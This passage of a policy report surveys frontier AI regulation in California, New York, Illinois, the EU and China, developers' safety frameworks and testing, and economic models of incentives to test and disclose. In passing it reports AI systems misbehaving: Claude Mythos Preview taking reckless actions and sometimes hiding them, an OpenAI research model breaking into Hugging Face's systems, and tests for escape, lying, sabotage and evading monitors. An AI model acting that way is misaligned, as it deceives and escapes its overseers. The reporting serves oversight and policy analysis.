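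The amending bill published by the New York State Senate repeats California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and nearly all of the subjects a framework must cover. It removes the ban on dangerous releases. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which may make vague frameworks easier to challenge. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred.

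Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Although this requirement resembles licensing, the bill does not require companies to submit test results or give officials safety grounds for rejecting a filing. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed.

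A more important difference is that New York sets up an office inside its financial regulator. The large developers pay for the office, which can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, without waiting for the legislature. This partly addresses the complaint that statutes go out of date, although the bill mentions new disclosures and not minimum safety standards.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied, so a company with lax rules might still pass. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine regards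 the three state laws as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. Federal law could still preempt all three, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Where the European Union goes further

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply even if a company's own policy is undemanding.

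The Act also covers more models. Its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is a tenth of the American one, and the Commission can designate smaller models that it considers just as risky. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more kinds of harm too, including large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure.

A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out the details, and its safety and security chapter gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it goes on the market. They promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

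This is still largely self-regulation. The company runs most of the tests and writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act's duties. The public may learn less than in California, because signatories need only publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

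California and the EU differ most in what the regulator can do with the information. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it has met its main duty in California, but in Europe the AI Office could find its measures inadequate and order better ones, or have the model withdrawn. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million.

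According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the duties began a year before these powers, but the Commission could not investigate or punish anyone under them until August. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, that delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

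The AI Office may use its powers sparingly. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Staffing is another limit. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

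Strict rules might also reduce Europeans' access to new models. In a June 2026 report for the research group GovAI, Lidiard and colleagues note that companies have sometimes released frontier models late in the EU and Britain, or not at all. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act can't be the only reason.

### China checks the answers

China requires more before launch than any of these laws. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots, the provider must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The provider does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, and officials review the filing and can test the service. In practice companies wait for registration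 before opening the service, so registration works much like a licence.

A 2024 technical standard shows what the assessment covers. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The standard also requires checks on samples of the training data.

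The Chinese government has set numerical pass marks, which Western laws leave out, but they apply to what a chatbot tells its users, so a harmless model could fail because of its answers about politics. None of the five groups requires developers to measure how well a model can break into computer systems or whether it would evade its developer's control. A model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws could therefore pass if its answers were acceptable. The measures also cover only services to the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without any assessment under them.

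## How do developers test a model and decide on its release?

The laws leave most of the testing to the companies, so the best guide to what happens before a release is the developers' own safety frameworks, which are older than the laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recounts that the idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks became a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, which helps explain why SB 53 reads so much like a company policy.

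The leading developers follow roughly the same steps, starting with a decision about which abilities would be dangerous.

### Setting the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research). It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion, so a disaster could meet it and still be far too small for OpenAI's framework. The company has other safety rules for lesser harms.

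Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, because a Critical model could do serious damage before any customer has used it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

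OpenAI measures how much more a model helps a would-be attacker than the tools that existed in 2021. The fixed date matters because if the company compared each new model with the previous one, each might add too little danger to cross the threshold.

Companies can set different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress, or where models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If AI research sped up threefold, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, while OpenAI might not have. Neither number is obviously wrong, because nobody knows at what speed a company would lose control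 of the process.

### Measuring what the model can do

A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, which would hide some of its abilities in a test. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available software around it. This approximates what a skilled attacker could get from the model after defeating its safeguards. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

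The first tests are automated, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. If the committee in charge wants more evidence, it can order slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attacks on the model by human experts.

That committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. It judges whether a model has crossed a threshold by considering both the model's scores and the quality of the tests, so it can order more work on a model with a reassuring score or discount an alarming score from a poor test. Some of this discretion is unavoidable with such new tests, but it also means that outsiders can't tell from the scores alone what OpenAI will decide.

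Some models are exempt from most of the process. The framework covers new models and major updates that have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and whose risks the company has not already dealt with. A smaller model made from one that stayed below the High threshold normally needs no extra safety measures.

### Testing the safeguards and the model's behaviour

A model's dangerous ability can cause harm if a malicious user exploits it or if the model misuses it on its own. OpenAI assesses the safeguards against each risk separately.

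Red teams act as malicious users and try to get past each safeguard, and OpenAI can measure how much effort a successful attack takes. It can also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks and measure how long it takes to block a new one. The company once reran its ability tests on the model with the safeguards on, but it now calls that approach flawed. A filter that stops every question on a fixed list may still fail against someone who spends a week rephrasing the questions.

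Developers can test a model's behaviour by putting it in a situation where cheating would help it and watching what it does. OpenAI counts trying to escape a restricted environment, or lying to please the user, as evidence against the model.

The timing of these tests matters because staff use a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what happens at each stage:

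- During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's behaviour, so it keeps the model off the internet and monitors it.
- Before internal deployment, it tests whether the model gets around restrictions. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to act, and checks how easy the model is to monitor. (A model that writes its plan to cheat into its reasoning is easier to catch than one that doesn't.)
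- Before external deployment, it runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI considers internal deployment a major change in risk, because the model can then access the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. OpenAI tightened its requirements at every stage after a research model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

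OpenAI also thinks developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it. In late September, the company said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for this.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the decision. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without its advice. The board can reverse a decision.

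Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterward. But the board and the Trust must both approve the company's risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This extra check is sensible because any developer could use that argument to excuse almost any release.

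According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a model's safety case before broad deployment. A safety case is a documented argument that the model is safe enough.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers extra safeguards | Dangerous ability in chemical or biological weapons or automated research, or a model in a position to commit serious sabotage | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | Reaching a "critical capability level" |
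| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | An internal governance body |
| Can an outsider stop a release? | No, though the Trust must approve in one situation | No | No |

OpenAI's version is the oldest of the three. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was replacing it, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI committed to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had worked out what safeguards the model would need, which the text did not specify.

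The Anthropic column has no cybersecurity threshold because the policy's table of dangerous abilities leaves the subject out, even though Anthropic had built the model that made cyber abilities a political issue three months before this version took effect. Anthropic notes that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety, so the omission does not mean that it ignores the risk. But the table does not show how good at hacking a model would have to be before Anthropic held it back.

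Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets levels of ability at which a model needs extra measures. The latest version raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, so that it covers threats from insiders and well-resourced criminals. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement but finds the new section on governance thin and outside accountability limited.

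Outsiders have some part in all three systems, mostly as testers and critics. OpenAI uses independent testers when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. Anthropic spells out most fully what a reviewer may do. A reviewer with no financial interest in the company gets a nearly complete copy of its risk report and may publish disagreements with the report. But Anthropic must arrange a full review only if the Trust requests one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information.

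The review also comes late. Anthropic's executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. The company sends it to the reviewer within a week of that, then allows 30 days for comments. The criticism could therefore appear more than a month after the decision, too late to delay it, though it could still embarrass the company and might influence the next decision. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

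### What the developer publishes

Developers usually publish the system card with the model. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may summarise or remove details to protect its intellectual property or public safety. Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final report uncut, so they could notice if the public version was misleading.

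A company's legally enforceable commitments may be in a different document from its better-known voluntary policy. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations in California and Europe. It applies parts of the Preparedness Framework and adds subjects such as harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes some of its internal practices as going beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents. A company might therefore break a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy without violating the framework that California can enforce.

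### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic deployed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page in an online guide to the model. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect the same day. On 7 April, the company published the model's 244-page *System Card* (2026), which describes a "striking leap" in its test scores. It was Anthropic's first system card for a model that it was not putting on general sale.

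Anthropic held the model back because of its skill at breaking into software, which is as useful to someone attacking a program as to someone repairing it. Another summary of the card, also called *Claude Mythos Preview*, explains that the model could find and exploit zero-days without human guidance.

The results of the behaviour tests were more mixed. *Overview*, the front page of the same online guide, reports that destructive actions in testing fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. Attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads succeeded about 20% of the time against earlier models, but almost never against Mythos. Yet Mythos also posed the greatest alignment risk of any Anthropic model, meaning the risk of acting against its developer's or user's intentions.

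This is partly because people trust a reliable model with more. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes a passage describing how Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely, often with more access and less supervision than they had given earlier models. When Mythos failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos seemed to hide that they had done so.

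A better-behaved model can be a bigger risk if it is used more. A fall from 25% to 0.8% cuts the rate of destructive actions by a factor of about 30. If staff then gave the model, for illustration, 100 times as many tasks of the kind in the test, the number of destructive actions would still roughly triple. Each failure could also do more damage, because a more capable model can do more before anyone notices.

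Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give the model to selected organisations for defensive work, instead of releasing it generally. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) names Microsoft and Apple among those with access. Such companies could find and fix flaws in software used by hundreds of millions of people before criminals had an equally capable model.

Most of the fixes needed before a wider release were outside the model. Anthropic could have trained Mythos to be worse at finding flaws, but that would have made it useless to the defenders too. Software makers needed time to fix the flaws, and Anthropic needed safeguards that would stop an attacker without stopping a programmer checking their own code. By June, Anthropic was offering a public version, Fable.

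Anthropic's own policy does not seem to have required it to hold Mythos back, which strengthens Lyons's argument that the decision to do so shows self-policing at work. The policy's table of thresholds still had no entry for cyber abilities in July, so an official who could only check whether Anthropic was following the table would have had no grounds to stop a general release. Anthropic's judgement worked better here than its written rules, which supports the view that rules written in advance will miss new dangers.

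But if no rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos, it could also have sold the model to everyone. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, would probably have required adequate safeguards before release, because an ability to find and exploit zero-days unaided in major operating systems and browsers fits its description of High and might have reached Critical. Two careful companies could thus reach the same decision even if only one had a policy that called for it and the other left the choice to its executives.

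No public authority had to approve the decision or Anthropic's choice of partners, and US officials took a larger role only afterwards. That choice concerned public safety as well as business, since it determined whose systems got early protection. A large software company can pass the benefit on to its users by fixing its products, but a hospital running software that its maker no longer updates would gain little, and it had no say in the choice of partners.

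Outsiders also had little way to check what Anthropic said. Ars Technica took no position on whether Mythos was really too good at finding bugs to release. Partners could test the model themselves, but most other people had to rely on the company's account. Claiming that a product is too powerful to sell is also good publicity, so a company's restraint is hard for outsiders to judge, even if the claim is true.

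Anthropic's corrections show one benefit of publishing so much. The day after the system card appeared, the company removed a quotation from an older model that it had attributed to Mythos. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the model, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked one key part of the system for monitoring Mythos, not the whole system. The clarification matters because readers need to know how much of a safeguard the company has tested before they can decide how far to trust it. When it made the clarification, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for more than six weeks.

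## Do developers have reason to keep their promises, and do they?

Anthropic held Mythos back although its written policy doesn't seem to have required it. Whether another company would do the same depends partly on who bears the losses when a release goes wrong. Lyons expects developers to police themselves because a disaster would drive away customers and damage their reputations. Economists have several reasons to think this incentive, though real, is too weak.

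### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a harm that a deal does to people who took no part in it. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer, while the developer has already been paid. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of the harm, but limited liability caps its shareholders' losses at what they invested. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, the owners would lose no more if it were ten times bigger.

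Competition adds to the problem. A company that spends a month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each company may skimp on testing even if all of them would prefer that everyone test properly.

An invented example shows how these incentives combine. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a harm that would cost society $50 billion. The firm can pay at most $2 billion. A $30 million test would find enough problems to cut the chance of harm to 0.2%.

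Without the test, the firm's expected loss is 1% of 2,000, or 20. With the test, it is 0.2% of 2,000, or 4. The test therefore saves the firm 16 and costs it 30, so a firm that cares only about money skips it. But the test would cut society's expected loss from 500 to 100, a saving of more than ten times what the test costs.

Changing the assumptions changes the firm's decision:

| Change to the example | What the test saves the firm | What the test costs the firm | Does the firm test? |
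|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 30 | No |
| A disaster would also lose the firm 3,000 in future business | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Victims can collect up to 10,000, from the firm or its parent company | 80 | 30 | Yes |
| The firm must insure against the whole harm | 400 | 30 | Yes |
| A disaster would lose the firm 3,000 in future business, but a rival takes 100 in sales during the test | 40 | 130 | No |

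The firm starts testing once a disaster would cost it more than 3,750 in total. Damage to its reputation can raise the cost above that level, as Lyons expects, if the public learns whose model caused the harm and customers leave. Compulsory insurance works even better in theory, because an insurer that charges for the expected harm would cut the premium by 400 for a firm that tests. But the insurer has to be willing to sell the policy and able to judge the test, and major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from companies' liability cover.

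In the last row, competition cancels out the effect of reputation. The firm loses sales by running the test, but this costs society little because the customers still get a model from another company. If every company had to run the test, none would lose sales by running it. A company could therefore sincerely support a rule that it would not follow alone.

### When developers are too optimistic

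The firm in the example knows the odds, but in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) examine what happens when a developer and the public disagree about them. In their model, one developer sells an AI system to many identical households over two periods. Each user benefits, but each user's use may also harm every household, for example by making fraud easier. Nobody knows at the start how large the harm will be.

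The developer can release the system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group, which the economists call beta testing. The trial may reveal the harm in time to withdraw the system in the second period. The results depend heavily on two further assumptions, that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the developer suffers no more from the harm than a single household does.

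Let *v* be what the system is worth to a user and *h* the harm that one user's use is expected to do to each household. With *N* households, plus the developer, the rules for releasing to everyone straight away are:

- the developer releases if *h* ≤ *v*
- society would want a release only if (*N* + 1)*h* ≤ *v*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are a million households, a user would pay $100, and each user's use does a tenth of a cent of harm to each household. The total harm per user is about $1,000, ten times the benefit, so society would want a limited trial first. The developer takes only a tenth of a cent of that harm into account, so it releases to everyone. If it is also optimistic, it may expect even less harm.

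A developer that is worried enough will run a trial without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, as an example of the kind of trial they mean. But in their model, unregulated developers skip trials that society would want, and they include too many people in the trials they do run because they ignore most of the harm those trials might do.

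The textbook remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax. A government could charge it after the harm occurs, much as a court awards damages. In the model, this works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risks. It fails if the developer is too optimistic, because a developer that is sure nothing will go wrong expects to pay nothing. In the earlier example, a developer that had to pay for the whole harm but thought the risk was a twentieth of its true size would expect the test to save only 20, and would skip it.

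The government could instead tax developers in advance for the harm it expects. To get every decision right, it would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs and charge optimists more, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists. A flat tax per user gives them no reason to pretend, and it can still keep a harmful system off the market in the second period by taking all the revenue. But in the first period, some developers would run trials that are too big and others would run trials that are too small.

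Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose regulation in two stages. When the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to a set number of users. It then reviews the results and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. When uncertainty is low, the developer can release to everyone immediately. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the limit applies to optimistic and pessimistic developers alike. The scheme also works under limited liability, which makes taxes even less effective.

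This is a form of licensing, and the proof that it is ideal depends on measuring welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator in the model shares. A regulator who was too fearful would block useful systems, as critics accuse the FDA of doing with beta blockers. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out competition between developers to release first. If a release is irreversible, as it is for open-weight AI models, the regulator can only allow or forbid it, though a developer could still run a trial on its own computers before publishing the weights.

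The economists accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risks, and courts can make developers pay for the damage. Lyons thinks developers do know much more. The case for two-stage approval is strongest for harms that developers and regulators disagree about most and that a developer could not pay for, such as a large cyberattack.

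### Rules that let someone else pay

A badly placed rule can be worse than having no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; a version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026) studies a chain of two companies, one that makes a general-purpose model and one that turns it into a product such as a medical note-taker. Each company decides how much safety to add, at a cost that rises steeply as it adds more. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

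In the paper's simplest case, both companies have the same costs. If they also split the revenue equally, its formulas give these results, in arbitrary units:

| | No rules | Minimum of 0.38 for the finished app only | Minimum of 0.5 for the model and 1 for the finished app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the model maker | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the app maker | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
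| Safety of the finished app | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Model maker's profit | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.25 |
| App maker's profit | 0.188 | 0.046 | 0.25 |

In the middle column, the rule backfires. The model maker knows that the app maker must reach 0.38 regardless, so it stops spending on safety. It loses 0.060 in revenue because the app is less safe, but saves 0.0625 in costs. The app maker does more work for much less profit, and the product is less safe than it would be without the rule. In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while requiring nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

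The effect occurs only when the minimum is lower than the safety the companies would have reached on their own. Laufer stresses that the model does not measure any existing law. Because safety earns revenue in the model, it applies better to faults that customers notice than to harm to strangers. Still, the result is a reason for caution about proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. The White House framework of March 2026, which would leave AI to existing regulators, would put most of the duties on the companies that build on AI models.

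In the last column, both companies have to do more, and both earn more. They could not reach this outcome with a promise alone, because once the model maker had spent its share, the app maker would profit by doing less than it had agreed to. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation, since a rule lets each rely on the other.

Companies' support for regulation also has less flattering explanations. In August 2026 OpenAI called for a stronger version of SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI made the request a month after its models had hacked Hugging Face, when it had good reason to look responsible. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave without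 one.

### Scoring the White House promises

The theory predicts that companies will keep promises that are cheap to fulfill or that help them sell products, and neglect the others. The eight promises that companies made to the Biden White House offer a rough test. Sixteen companies had signed them by July 2024, and the promises remained in place after the repeal of Biden's executive order.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They answered each question for each company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

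The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They also did badly on encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which is also a way to advertise them. The 92% average for watermarking is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks.

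This pattern fits the theory, but the study can't show that a company broke its word. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, but not on how they kept their other promises. A company might protect its weights very well but say little about it, since describing its security can help attackers. Some disclosure is possible, though, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 67% in this area. A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed anything, because the company might have done the same work anyway.

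Many of the promises were also too vague to break. The companies agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to "advance" privacy, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers recommend that future promises state what evidence would show that they were kept and require companies to publish it.

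More specific promises also led to disputes. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that campaigners worried Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models failed to meet its commitments on testing and transparency. At the same time, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all still sharing models with government testers in the United States and Britain, though no law required them to.

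### What a framework commits a company to

Safety frameworks are much more detailed than the White House promises, but a detailed framework does not necessarily commit a developer to act. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified passages of OpenAI's framework by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand action by each decision-maker.

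They concluded that the framework requests tests for only a few kinds of risk, covering parts of 3 of the 24 categories in a widely used list, and demands no tests. They also concluded that it encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" dangerous abilities and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models against the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

The last conclusion is the most important, and OpenAI's text plainly supports it. The others are less convincing. OpenAI stopped using the label "medium" because it had never triggered any safeguards, so "tolerates" would be a fairer word than "encourages". OpenAI also tests for many risks outside the framework, including hallucinations, bias and deception. On the claim that the framework demands nothing, Coggins and colleagues observe that it is physically just a PDF file, but so is any company's policy. They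 studied the framework's wording, not OpenAI's conduct, so their results show only what the company could do without breaking its rules.

One clause addresses racing by letting OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area where another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition keeps OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards in the industry, but it would not prevent a gradual decline in which each company stays slightly ahead of a competitor that keeps getting worse.

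The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares the companies more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas against absolute standards. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and China's Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

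No company did better than D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The experts also found that frameworks had "weak teeth", with few measurable thresholds or truly independent audits. Like Coggins and colleagues, the institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

These grades depend heavily on judgement. The experts chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and several are prominent critics of the industry. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. The ranking is more informative than the grades, because a stricter or more lenient panel would probably have shifted every company's grade in the same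 direction. Ratings of the models themselves also vary widely. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of how models behave when they act on their own.

Mistral's last place is awkward for supporters of both regulation and laissez-faire. The company is based in the EU, which has the strictest Western AI law, but the European Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August. So at the time of the ratings, a European company that neglected safety had little more to fear from regulators than an American one.

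### Anthropic's promise to pause

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

Anthropic's change drew the most attention because the promise had been central to its policy. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In the third version, from February 2026, it no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute's experts called such changes a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse this one.

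Anthropic has since said it supports having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and OpenAI has said much the same. As the institute describes their proposals, several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. No company promises to stop first. The proposals also leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

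The argument for the change, which also appears in the last row of the first table, is that a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden, while the public may be little safer if its competitors continue. The public might even be less safe if the company that pauses is the most careful one. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The unilateral promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when competition made it hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models were becoming more dangerous. Customers, employees and officials who had relied on the promise had no way to enforce it.

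On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

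One of them was Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic first in July. The ranking and the criticism are consistent, because the most careful company in an industry may still not be careful enough. The statement is a judgement on known facts and adds little new evidence about Anthropic's conduct. Because it came shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, it tests whether reputation works as Lyons expects. If investors and customers ignore such criticism, companies have little reputational reason to keep a costly promise.

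Anthropic behaved better after February than the loss of the promise might suggest. Six weeks later it gave up revenue by withholding Mythos from general sale. But holding back one model while continuing to develop others means giving up far less than a pause would, and Anthropic could still supply Mythos to large customers. The episode shows that the company will accept some losses for safety, but it is little evidence of whether the company would ever stop development.

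### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the Preparedness Framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the system card, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High as a precaution.

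Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The framework calls for safeguards to stop models with High cyber abilities from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and had therefore also violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

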